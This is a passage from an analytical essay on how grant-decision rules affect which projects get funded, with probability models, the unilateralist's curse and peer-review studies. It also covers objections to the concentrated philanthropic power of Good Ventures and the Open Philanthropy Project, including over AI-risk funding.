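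Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reviewer independently approves a good but unconventional project with probability 0.3 and a bad one with probability 0.1. If two reviewers must both agree, they approve 0.3² = 9% of the good projects and 0.1² = 1% of the bad ones. If there are five separate funders with one reviewer each, and any one of them is enough, the chances are

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83% for a good project

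1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% for a bad one

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) covered the general case, in which a project needs at least k approvals from n reviewers. If each reviewer approves with probability p, the project's chance is the sum, for every j from k to n, of

C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers from n. The table applies these formulas to 2,000 projects, of which one in twenty is good.

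| Rule | Good projects funded (of 100) | Bad projects funded (of 1,900) | Share of funded projects that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30 | 190 | 14% |
| Two reviewers must both agree | 9 | 19 | 32% |
| At least two of five reviewers must agree | 47 | 155 | 23% |
| Any one of five funders, with one reviewer each | 83 | 778 | 10% |
| Any one of five funders, with two reviewers each who must both agree | 38 | 93 | 29% |

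Removing the second sign-off adds 21 good projects and 171 bad ones. A single sign-off is therefore better only if a success is worth more than 171/21, or about 8.1, times the loss from a failure. If a failure wastes a $1 million grant, a success has to be worth more than about $8.1 million.

The break-even point falls to about 3.9 if one project in ten is good and rises to about 42 if one in a hundred is. The Green Revolution would easily exceed either figure. But nobody knows how many unpromising proposals a funder would have to support to find another success like it, so the size of past successes does not show whether deciding with few approvals leads to better choices.

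The numbers also partly support Karnofsky's wish to defer to specialists. Suppose a specialist approves 60% of good projects instead of 30%, and still approves 10% of bad ones. Requiring a generalist to agree would lose 42 of the 60 good projects the specialist approved. The specialist should then decide alone if a success is worth more than about 4.1 times the loss from a failure, roughly half the earlier figure.

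All this assumes that the funder can pay for every project the reviewers approve. If there is only enough money for 28 projects, requiring two approvals yields exactly 28, of which nine are good, while picking 28 at random from the 220 that one reviewer liked yields about four good ones. Requiring two approvals is then better, however valuable a success is. Good Ventures, by contrast, had far more money in its early years than staff time to find good uses for it, so the case for requiring only one approval is stronger there than at most foundations.

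Reviewers may also change how strict they are. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, they set a lower bar when they know a colleague will check their decision and a higher one when they know nobody will. If their standards are fixed, a worse set of projects favours the hierarchy. But in an example with equal gains and losses where reviewers could adjust their standards, the polyarchy did better when fewer than half the projects were good. A foundation that adds a second signature may therefore be less careful than the table suggests, because each person relies on the other.

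### Few approvals or few funders?

An odd idea is more likely to be funded when each foundation requires few approvals and there are many foundations to ask. In the example, a good project's chance rises from 9% to 30% when a funder drops the second sign-off, and falls from 83% to 30% when five separate funders become one. Good Ventures required few approvals, but in its first years of funding AI safety there were few other large funders to ask.

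In this model, a field with only one funder gains 21 good projects and 171 bad ones when a second independent funder enters, the same as when a single funder drops a second sign-off. So anyone who thinks successes are valuable enough to justify dropping the sign-off should also want a second funder. The benefit shrinks as more funders join. A fifth adds only about 7 good projects and 125 bad ones, which is worthwhile if a success is worth more than about 17 times the loss from a failure.

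Five cautious funders that each require two sign-offs would support more good projects than one bold funder (38 instead of 30) and fewer than half as many bad ones. They would need up to ten reviewers, which is expensive, but the comparison shows that a field can tolerate some bureaucracy if applicants can apply to several funders.

Karnofsky wrote that he was more optimistic about a world in which individuals pursue ideas that excite them than about one in which people must first reach consensus. That world needs many individuals with money. Letting two people decide how to spend one very large fortune makes it easier for them to pursue an unusual idea, but does little to help anyone else pursue theirs.

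The number of people who read a proposal matters, as well as the number who must approve it. In the table, a group of five in which any two can approve a project finds more good projects than a single reviewer and accepts fewer bad ones. Tuna and Karnofsky, by contrast, were a group of two who both had to agree, which is an odd rule for a funder looking for hits. If either could have approved a grant alone, they would have funded 51 of the 100 good projects instead of 9, and 361 bad ones instead of 19.

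The drawback of having few funders is clearest when the main one says no. Karnofsky's doubts about AI risk mattered so much while he held them because few other donors of similar size were available. In the example, a single reviewer has a 70% chance of rejecting a good project, but the chance that all five funders reject it is only 17%.

### Reviewers who share friends

The example treats each reviewer's judgement as independent, which is clearly wrong for Tuna and Karnofsky. They worked together every day and heard from many of the same advisers. Suppose that half the time the second reviewer simply shares the first one's opinion, and otherwise judges independently. They will then both approve

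0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3² = 19.5% of good projects

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1² = 5.5% of bad projects

The second reviewer now stops 45% of the bad projects that the first one lets through, instead of 90%. The break-even point is still 8.1, but the choice between one signature and two matters less. Shared opinions also reduce the benefit of having separate funders. If the five funders all share one opinion half the time, a good project's chance of being funded falls from 83% to about 57%. If they always agree, they are no better than a single funder.

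Friendship can also make reviewers more likely to approve an idea, whether or not it is good. Karnofsky accepted that staff faced a "greatly elevated risk" of losing their objectivity when a grant involved their relationships. But he refused to bar his friends from advising him or asking for money. He argued that if a few projects would account for most of the good his organization did, he needed to hear from some of the people whose opinions he valued most.

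Instead, the staff would disclose their connections to the decision-makers, look for the strongest counterarguments and consult colleagues without such ties. These are sensible precautions against favouritism, but they are less useful against a mistake that everyone shares, since many of the colleagues belonged to the same movement. From August 2017 the project no longer wrote publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it worked with, which made it harder for outsiders to judge how independent its advice was.

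Some evidence comes from investing. Tristan Fitzgerald and Korok Ray studied people who judged start-ups for a venture capital accelerator, a programme that helps new companies. According to Hacamo (2025), who discussed their paper, judges working alone gave higher scores to founders who shared their gender, ethnicity or school, but this bias largely disappeared when judges worked in groups. Deciding by consensus was also better on average for finding good companies, although letting one enthusiast decide may have been better for finding exceptional ones.

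### The most optimistic funder

Having many funders is dangerous if a bad project can do more than waste money. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want to do good and can each start the same project without the others' consent. Each estimates the project's value, with some error. If the project is harmful, the person who overestimates it most goes ahead, even if everyone else decides against it. The larger the group, the more likely someone is to make a large enough mistake to start it.

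Suppose a project's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person will wrongly think the project is worthwhile about 16% of the time. With five people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 58%, even if none of them is selfish or biased.

This applies to a grant when any one funder can pay for the whole project, the funders judge it separately, and the harm would fall on people other than the funder. Most failed research grants do not meet the last condition, because the funder mainly loses its own money, a loss already included in the 8.1 calculation. A grant to publish a method for making a dangerous virus would meet that condition, and so might a grant that sped up the development of unsafe AI. For projects like these, four earlier refusals should worry a fifth funder a great deal.

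The funders could reduce the problem by sharing their reasoning, taking a vote or setting a higher bar. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that bar for projects whose value varies as much as the errors in estimating it. A person deciding alone could accept any estimate above zero, but each of two people should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. Letting one person decide would also solve the problem. A field with a single large funder avoids the curse this way, but it has no protection against that funder's mistakes.

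The opposite problem arises when every member of a group can block a project. The most pessimistic member then decides for everyone, and good projects fail too often. A foundation creates this problem when it requires more people to approve a grant, so Karnofsky's principle gets some support from people who were arguing mainly for caution.

Bostrom and colleagues also admitted that history may count against their argument, since mavericks have produced a lot of progress. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, emphasizes this concession. Another reply, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that the curse is not a flaw in collective action as such, because people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. This is right in principle, but in practice a funder needs some idea of how many others have considered and rejected a project,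 and applicants have little reason to say.

### Champions and panels

Some venture capital firms use a rule close to Karnofsky's ideal. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 55 of the largest American firms, and 35 answered. For the youngest companies, 60% of the firms let a single enthusiastic partner, or "champion", invest whatever the others thought. Another 30% let a champion invest unless somebody vetoed it. For more mature companies, whose returns vary less, the same firms mostly required a majority or unanimous agreement.

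Their explanation is that an exceptional young company is often outstanding in one respect and mediocre in others, so partners who notice different things will disagree about it and its average score will be unimpressive. AI risk looked similar in 2014, when the stakes seemed enormous but the existing organisations were weak and it was unclear what money could achieve.

In a model by Malenko and colleagues, a fund with five partners and 25 investments had a 55.7% chance of at least one tenfold return if any partner could choose an investment (the champion rule), 20.2% under majority voting and 15% if all had to agree. *Catching outliers*, the later version of the paper, which the Journal of Finance accepted in 2024, found that the champion rule is best only if a few projects are worth vastly more than the rest. The rule also fails when partners have strong private reasons to push their favourites,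 so the friendships that Karnofsky was willing to accept are a bigger problem under it than under majority voting.

The surveyed firms averaged about ten partners on the committee, any of whom might become a champion. Good Ventures had no such group. The 50/40/10 rule created something closer to one, because it let several programme officers act as champions for part of their budgets.

Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy research. Outside experts score its proposals, but a programme director decides which ones to recommend, and the agency's head nearly always agrees. Using data on 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015 and on 165 finished projects, Goldstein and Kearney found that 55% of the finished projects would not have been funded if the agency had simply chosen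 the proposals with the highest average scores. When reviewers disagreed, directors tended to prefer proposals that at least one reviewer had rated highly.

The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others at producing publications, patent applications and commercial interest, except that projects whose harshest reviewer had given them a particularly low score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. It is encouraging that the directors could overrule the experts with so little harm to these results, but Goldstein and Kearney could not see what the rejected high-scoring projects would have achieved. They also had at most six years of results, too few to tell whether any of the projects was a major success.

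Scientists seem to want funders to take more of these chances. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, showed experienced biomedical researchers real project summaries with invented review scores and asked which they would fund. The researchers preferred projects that divided reviewers, and would accept an average score 0.1 points lower, on a nine-point scale, if the variance was one point higher. Following the preferences of those with the most relevant expertise would change about 10% of funding decisions when money is tight. The study measured only what scientists prefer, and they may be wrong about which projects succeed.

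Companies seem to have a similar bias against unusual ideas. In *Evaluating novelty*, Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues found that panels at a large professional services firm gave more money to projects with some novelty, but less to those that were too novel.

Studies of panel size, however, mostly favour more reviewers. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites several studies in which individual reviewers' scores had a reliability of only about 0.2, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, though other studies found much higher figures. If one reviewer's reliability is r, the average of n reviewers' scores has a reliability of nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). If r is 0.2, the average has a reliability of 0.33 with two reviewers, 0.56 with five and 0.71 with ten.

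Researchers disagree about how many reviewers are best. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes an NIH simulation, based on more than 80,000 applications, in which the ideal number was four. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* cites one study in which five was the best compromise and another in which panels were most reliable with about ten members. Two decision-makers is fewer than any of these studies found best.

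However, these studies measure consistency, and a panel can be consistently wrong. *Registered report protocol*, a 2025 plan for a study of disagreement among reviewers, quotes a recent literature review that calls peer review "at best, a weak predictor" of how well research will turn out. A larger panel makes decisions less arbitrary, but it may do this by reliably rejecting the unusual projects that a hits-based funder wants.

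In 2024 the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, tested what a second, separate group of selectors would add. It sent 140 proposals in the humanities and social sciences both to a traditional panel and to a process in which applicants reviewed one another's work, and promised to fund the choices of both. According to *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation*, the panel chose 11 proposals and the applicants chose 10. Three proposals were chosen by both groups, compared with about one expected by chance. Seven of the 18 winners would have received nothing if the panel had been the only judge. This shows how much a second funder can help applicants, although it is too early to say whether those seven projects were good.

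Some funders have tried to get the advantages of a champion while keeping their panels. In its Villum Experiment programme, the Villum Foundation in Denmark has a panel of 21 reviewers, three of whom rate each anonymous application. Every reviewer can also cast one decisive vote for a proposal that seems out of the ordinary, and the foundation tries to fund all the proposals that receive one. Nobody has shown that this method selects better research. Few projects win only because of such a vote, so it will take many years to collect enough of them to measure the effect, as Feliciani (2026) points out in *Wildcard in the review panel*.

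## What are the objections to giving so few people this much power?

Two people may choose better grants than a committee would, but that does not give them a right to so much influence over public problems. It also does not resolve concerns about the friends they listen to, the donors they discourage or the researchers who come to rely on them. Some of these objections apply to the partnership in 2011–2014, and others mainly to what grew out of it.

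### Nobody elected them

Rob Reich, the Stanford professor who joined GiveWell's board in December 2013, is a prominent critic of large foundations. In an essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he argues that other taxpayers help pay for philanthropists' gifts. If Annie, who pays income tax at 15%, and Bill, who pays it at 39%, each give $1,000 to the same food bank and deduct the gift from their taxable income, it costs Annie $850 and Bill $610. Most Americans get no subsidy because they take a standard deduction instead of listing their gifts. The federal government gave up more than $50 billion in revenue through these subsidies in 2016, and more than two-thirds of the benefit went where the richest tenth chose to give.

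Tuna and Moskovitz could use the same tax rules. Their two charities had received more than $480 million by the end of 2014. If the couple had deducted all of it at a 39% tax rate, the Treasury would have lost about $190 million. The actual loss was probably smaller because the law limits how much a donor can deduct in one year. However, people who donate shares also avoid tax on the shares' rise in value.

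Reich would replace the deduction with an equal tax credit for everyone, but he thinks the very rich would still have too much power. Unlike a company or a politician, a foundation has no customers or voters to lose when it makes bad decisions, and the people who know its work best rarely criticise it because they want its money. Americans used to worry about this more. For most of the 19th century nobody could create a grantmaking foundation without a legislature's permission, and in 1916 the lawyer Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, told senators that the Rockefeller Foundation was "inconsistent with our democratic aspirations".

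If advanced AI endangers everyone, everyone has an interest in how people try to make it safe. In 2015 two donors, a small staff and perhaps a dozen advisers decided which of these efforts Good Ventures would fund. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked at research centres on extinction risk, criticised this kind of arrangement in their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*. They argued that the study of human extinction had come to rely on moral views that few people hold, including a vision of a vast, technologically advanced future. They did not think a small, unrepresentative group should decide for everyone else which risks to take seriously.

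In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast episode *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022), the political theorist points out that a transfer of money may look desirable and still have other effects. She is concerned that a donor can help people while also putting them in a subordinate position. An AI researcher who lives on grants from Good Ventures may do excellent work, but has to care what one couple and their staff think of it.

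David Thorstad, a philosopher who often writes about effective altruism, argues in *Billionaire philanthropy* (2024) that rich donors also tend to favour the views and methods that made them successful, even in fields very different from the industries they came from. Karnofsky, who had worked at a hedge fund, compared hits-based giving to venture capital. Moskovitz fits this pattern less well, since he was dismissive of AI risk at first and largely deferred to his staff.

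In July 2015, while Reich was on GiveWell's board, *What's not to like about Effective Altruism?* (Gunther, 2015) reported him saying that nobody did a better job than GiveWell of evaluating charities that reduce suffering. But Reich also called effective altruists "unabashed technocrats" and suspected they would choose rule by experts if they could design a political system from scratch. Singer replied that Jeremy Bentham and his followers, who judged policies by their effect on wellbeing much as effective altruists do, were leaders of the movement for democratic reform in Britain. He admitted he did not know how many effective altruists value democracy for its own sake.

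Scott Alexander, a popular blogger sympathetic to effective altruism, gave a fuller defence in *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy* (Slate Star Codex, 2019). He used the example of Moskovitz and Tuna, who had paid to help poor defendants make bail, including through a charity called the Bronx Freedom Fund. The charity had found that 92% of suspects without such help pleaded guilty, while more than half of those with enough help to reach trial had all the charges dropped. If the government had taxed the money instead, he argued, it would have gone into a budget that already included $100 billion a year for prisons, police and prosecutors. He also thought critics exaggerated how powerful philanthropists are, because American billionaires gave away about $10 billion a year while the federal government spent $4 trillion, or 400 times as much. *Are billionaire philanthropists effective in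 their altruism* gives a similar ratio for 2024, comparing a federal budget of almost $7 trillion with $16 billion from the 50 largest donors.

A couple whose giving is tiny next to the federal budget can still decide much of what happens in a small field. Alexander estimated that the federal government spent only $369 million a year on programmes that were mainly about climate change, and in 2017 the Hewlett Foundation pledged $600 million over five years to the same cause. The field of AI risk was far smaller than that of climate change.

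Alexander is more persuasive about the value of having many independent funders. When President George W. Bush restricted federal money for stem cell research in 2001, private donors such as Eli Broad, who gave $25 million, helped keep it going. If all the money had come from one place, one bad decision could have ended the work. But this argument supports having hundreds of donors. It gives much less support to having one donor who pays for a large part of a field, because that donor's mistakes are also hard to escape. There was also no public vote on AI research grants, whereas voters decided the outcome when Moskovitz and Tuna backed a California ballot measure against small cages for farm animals.

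Some people also think Reich takes too narrow a view of accountability. *Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply to him in Boston Review, compares foundations with federal judges, who aren't elected but still respond to public opinion. Good Ventures and GiveWell exposed themselves to more of this informal pressure than most funders by publishing board recordings, reasons for grants and even a staff disagreement about AI. However, they did this voluntarily and could stop.

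The best democratic case for funding work on AI risk comes from Reich himself, who calls it the discovery argument. Politicians need results before the next election and companies need profits, so neither has much reason to pay for an experiment that may take decades. A foundation can pay for one because it answers to nobody. Reich compares a foundation's project to an audition, in which voters and officials see whether it works and decide whether the public should take it over. Andrew Carnegie paid to build more than 1,500 public libraries between 1911 and 1917 on condition that towns helped to support them, and the towns eventually took full responsibility.

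In June 2014 Berger used this argument to support work on global catastrophic risks, noting that it came from a member of GiveWell's board. It fits these risks well, since future generations cannot vote and a foundation is free to consider them. But Reich attached three conditions: foundations should be large enough to employ expert staff, close within about a century and let outsiders review their strategies. Good Ventures met the first through GiveWell, and its founders meant to spend their money within their lifetimes, but it had no regular outside review of the kind he suggested.

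In 2011–2014 this objection applies more to the arrangement than to anything done under it. Tuna and Moskovitz could already spend as they liked, but they had not yet given much through the Open Philanthropy Project, and nothing for AI. The objection became much more serious as the sums grew, and more serious again in 2017, when the project became an LLC managed by the donors and the people who had built it. Reich says rich donors can use LLCs to avoid the disclosure that the law requires of foundations.

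### Advisers with one very large client

GiveWell tells the public which charities to support, and in 2013 and 2014 Good Ventures supplied more than half the money donated on its recommendations. Benjamin Ross Hoffman, a blogger who wrote a long series on the two organisations, thought this was a conflict of interest even if everyone involved was honest. In *GiveWell*, he argued that an adviser with thousands of small clients has little to gain from studying any one of them, but an adviser with one dominant client will be tempted to learn what persuades that client, since a recommendation the client rejects does far less good. GiveWell's staff shared an office with Tuna, and Hoffman thought they would have had to work hard not to let her unintended reactions influence them.

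In a later part of the series, Hoffman argued that Tuna's control over individual grants made this worse. Her approval added nothing if she always agreed with the staff, but if she sometimes refused, they had a reason to propose what she would accept instead of what they thought best, and over time they might stop noticing the difference. He compared her to a customer who knows nothing about cars but stands over the mechanic asking questions. The customer feels in control and might catch an outright fraud, but is unlikely to get a better repair.

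This is an overstatement, because a second reader can also catch honest mistakes, as the example based on Sah and Stiglitz's model showed. But Hoffman identified a real drawback, which the 50/40/10 rule later reduced.

Hoffman wanted the relationship between Good Ventures and the staff to be explicit. Good Ventures could hire them, give them money unconditionally, or spend the money some other way. He thought a combination could also work if its terms were explicit, but that vague terms gave everyone the disadvantages of each arrangement.

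Hoffman saw another conflict in the advice on how much to give. The staff recommended that Good Ventures spend no more than 5% of its money a year, which left the other 95% available for projects they might recommend later. At that rate the money would last twenty years, even without investment returns. GiveWell didn't normally recommend that a charity receive more than it could use in the near future, and Hoffman doubted that the Open Philanthropy Project could have justified holding some $10 billion for itself by the same standard. The staff had ordinary reasons for caution, such as their small numbers, but they were advising a donor to save money whose use would depend largely on their own future advice.

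The personal ties were most conspicuous with OpenAI. In March 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project announced a grant of $30 million over three years, about 25 times what Good Ventures had given the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The project disclosed on its grant page that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The project's staff expected the main benefit to come from working closely with OpenAI rather than from the money, so the grant was partly meant to build good relations with its people. But Karnofsky was normally one of the two people who had to approve a grant, so unless he stepped aside, Tuna was the main check from outside this household.

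Readers could at least judge this for themselves. Five months later the project stopped writing publicly about personal relationships, so a similar announcement in 2018 might have left them out. There is no evidence that the OpenAI grant prompted the change.

Open Philanthropy answered that it had other ways to protect its judgement. Besides telling decision-makers about connections and consulting unconnected colleagues, it wanted its main staff to understand the most important questions themselves instead of trusting friends and advisers. Staff were also supposed to ask how a relationship might be distorting their view, and how much damage a project could do if the idea behind it was wrong. The question about damage mattered especially for OpenAI, which was building the technology Open Philanthropy was worried about. The rules are reasonable, but an outsider can't tell whether anyone followed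 them.

When Cremer and Kemp published their paper, they wrote that senior scholars had told them privately that criticizing leading effective altruists might cost them grants from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified, and they did not accuse any funder of making a threat. But researchers who know who pays for most of the work in their field may keep quiet without being threatened, so even a funder that wants criticism may hear less of it than it should.

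Hoffman's objection applies fully to the partnership's early years. GiveWell already shared an office with Tuna and depended heavily on her decisions before the conflicts over AI money arose.

Hoffman's *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* recommended separate organisations with separate offices. GiveWell and the Open Philanthropy Project formally separated in June 2017, which they had been planning before he wrote. The separation largely removed the conflict within GiveWell but did not make the Open Philanthropy Project independent of Good Ventures. The Project's successor conceded in 2025 that it had mostly worked as Good Ventures' outsourced staff, which is close to the first arrangement Hoffman had suggested.

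### Why should anyone else give?

A rich donor can also discourage others. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, a post from December 2014, describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who both like the same charity. It can use another $1 million, and each would be willing to pay all of it. If either learns that the other is going to give, they can keep their own money for something else. Each has a reason to hide their intentions and wait, so the charity doesn't know what to expect. GiveWell thought the two donors should be honest with each other and pay $500,000 each.

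That year, GiveWell's staff thought the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative should raise no more than $6.3 million, but a donor who planned to give it $1 million wanted it to have as much as $8.3 million. If GiveWell counted the promised gift towards its target, it would steer $1 million less to the charity, and the total would still be about $6.3 million, as if the donor had given nothing. If the donor had kept quiet until GiveWell's other readers had given, the charity would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell and the donor agreed on a target halfway between these two totals, $6.8 million. One reader disliked seeing a donor's opinion change a published target, but accepted the compromise because GiveWell had explained it openly.

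In 2014 Good Ventures expected to give slightly more to GiveWell's top charities than all individual donors combined. If it had waited until January and topped up each charity to its target, other donors' choices between those charities would have made no difference. So it announced its grants before December, when most people give. GiveWell also decided not to publish running totals of donations, and to alert donors only when a charity was certain to receive as much as it could use well.

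By 2015 the charities could use much more money, and GiveWell compared three ways for Good Ventures to share the cost with other donors. Good Ventures could fill the gap left after others had given, match their gifts dollar for dollar, or pay a fixed share regardless of what others gave. The table shows what would happen at an imaginary charity that can use $10 million.

| Good Ventures' approach | If small donors give $2 million | If small donors give $4 million | What one more small dollar adds |
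|---|---|---|---|
| Fills the gap | It gives $8 million; total $10 million | It gives $6 million; total $10 million | $0 |
| Matches | It gives $2 million; total $4 million | It gives $4 million; total $8 million | $2 |
| Pays a fixed half of the gap | It gives $5 million; total $7 million | It gives $5 million; total $9 million | $1 |

Filling a charity's whole funding gap is best for the charity this year, but it leaves small donors no reason to give. Matching their gifts encourages them, but it lets other people decide where Good Ventures' money goes. The staff chose to have Good Ventures cover a fixed 50% of most needs and all of the most important ones. They had no calculation showing that half was right. They mainly wanted a simple figure that did not depend on their forecast of what individuals would give, because a share based on that forecast would have amounted to filling the gap.

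This meant deliberately leaving good work unfunded. After paying for the highest priorities, Good Ventures covered $16.3 million of one $43.8 million need at the Against Malaria Foundation and left the remaining $27.5 million to other donors. At $5,000 per life saved, a figure Hoffman used for illustration, that would save 5,500 people. The loss would have been that large only if nobody else gave, and GiveWell expected individuals to give its charities tens of millions of dollars that year. But the staff were prepared to risk a loss of that size to keep those donors.

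Hoffman thought they had made a mistake. Good Ventures was so much richer than the other donors that he put its fair share above 80%, and he saw no sign that small donors were trying to exploit it. He also thought the policy created a false impression that money was scarce. Preventing the roughly 850,000 deaths a year from neglected tropical diseases, at $5,000 each, would cost about $4.2 billion, less than half the couple's fortune. So either the charities could not expand at close to that price, or Good Ventures could achieve something spectacular, which would attract more donors than an unfilled funding gap would. His calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the cost per death prevented would stay at $5,000 and that a disease eliminated from an area would not return.

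Karnofsky answered that a fair share should reflect what individuals might give in the long run, which he guessed was something like half. He also expected that if Good Ventures paid for everything, much of the money from small donors would go to less effective charities. Splitting the cost protected a valuable source of money if those donors would otherwise have given to worse charities or not at all. But if they would have looked for promising new projects, Good Ventures could have paid the full cost of the proven ones and left that search to them. Nobody tested what the small donors would have done, and GiveWell stopped using the splitting approach in 2016.

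Hoffman was more worried that a large funder would crowd out other people's attention. He knew of several effective altruists who had hesitated to investigate a possible grant because they assumed the Open Philanthropy Project was already handling it. He suggested that the project publish lists of its planned, current and abandoned investigations so others could see where to look.

One objection is that a large funder can lead other donors to give less. GiveWell was already struggling with this problem in 2011–2014, but only for charities that helped the global poor. In AI risk it arose in 2015, in a mild form. Good Ventures' grant to the Future of Life Institute filled a gap, but Musk had already promised his money to the same competition, so he could not respond by giving less. Later donors may well have assumed that Good Ventures would pay for whatever was worth funding.

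### A donor who can leave

GiveWell saw early on that depending on Good Ventures was dangerous. In a passage that Hoffman quotes, it said it did not want the foundation to pay for too much of its budget, because GiveWell would have to shrink suddenly if the two fell out. Fear of this, it thought, would make it hard to disagree with Good Ventures in the first place. GiveWell also wanted to stay accountable to the many individuals it was supposed to serve.

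The charities GiveWell recommended were in a similar position. Donors influenced by GiveWell gave the Against Malaria Foundation $5.9 million in 2012. In 2013 GiveWell took the charity off its list because it doubted the charity could use more money soon, and the figure fell to $2.5 million. By 2015, with the charity back on the list and Good Ventures giving heavily, it had risen to $38.3 million. The foundation had other supporters, but one small research group's opinion could more than halve its income from these donors or multiply it.

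In 2015 the project's staff expected to stop funding some groups eventually, and planned to recommend "exit grants" to give them time to adjust. They thought this would also serve the project's own interests, because charities might avoid a funder that often withdrew its support. Hoffman wanted to go further and make grants several times larger, so that charities, like Good Ventures, would have reserves lasting years. That would protect charities if the donor changed its mind, but make it harder for the donor to correct a bad choice.

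In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of smaller areas within its causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and would not normally enter new causes in the near future. Groups concerned with wild animals and with invertebrates, such as farmed shrimp and insects, were among those that lost support. Berger said the staff had also wanted to explore new fields that Good Ventures would not fund, such as research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and had relied heavily on Good Ventures' money, asked the public for about $3 million later that year.

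Good Ventures stopped funding some groups mainly because controversial grants take up a donor's time and energy and can damage their reputation. A shortage of money had little to do with it, since Good Ventures expected to keep increasing its giving overall. In the EA Forum discussion, Moskovitz declined to list the individual decisions because he thought more detail would give critics more to attack. Some groups therefore lost their main funder without a public explanation of what, if anything, was wrong with their work.

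Tuna and Moskovitz had never promised to support these groups forever, and many of the groups might not have existed without the couple's money. Donors would be very reluctant to fund anything if they could never withdraw. The cuts were also small, and AI risk remained one of Good Ventures' main causes. But Berger apologised to the affected groups for the surprise and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, particularly for work on global catastrophic risks. His staff still thought some of the abandoned areas deserved money, so the decision also showed that the rule of 2012 still held: the advisers could recommend whatever they liked, and the couple decided what to pay for.

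Nobody in AI risk depended on Good Ventures in 2011–2014, because it had not yet given the field anything. In those years, the objection to such dependence applies to GiveWell and its top charities. It applies to AI after 2015, as a few grants came to make up a large part of the field's income.

Berger's organisation had already begun to look for other donors, and the cuts made this more urgent. In 2024 it joined the Gates Foundation and others in starting a fund of more than $100 million to reduce lead poisoning. In 2025 it started a fund of about $120 million for economic growth and scientific progress, whose donors included Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Since it became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it has opened its programmes to outside donors and offered them free advice. Outside donors would have had to give about five times as much as they did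 in 2025 to replace Good Ventures entirely.

An AI researcher who loses a grant also can't replace it with money meant for lead poisoning. The most likely source of large new sums for AI safety is Anthropic's founders and employees, several of whom have known the project's leaders for many years. Their gifts could make the field much less dependent on one couple. But their wealth comes from a company that builds the technology the field is meant to make safe, and some of the researchers who ought to criticise that company may soon be asking them for grants.
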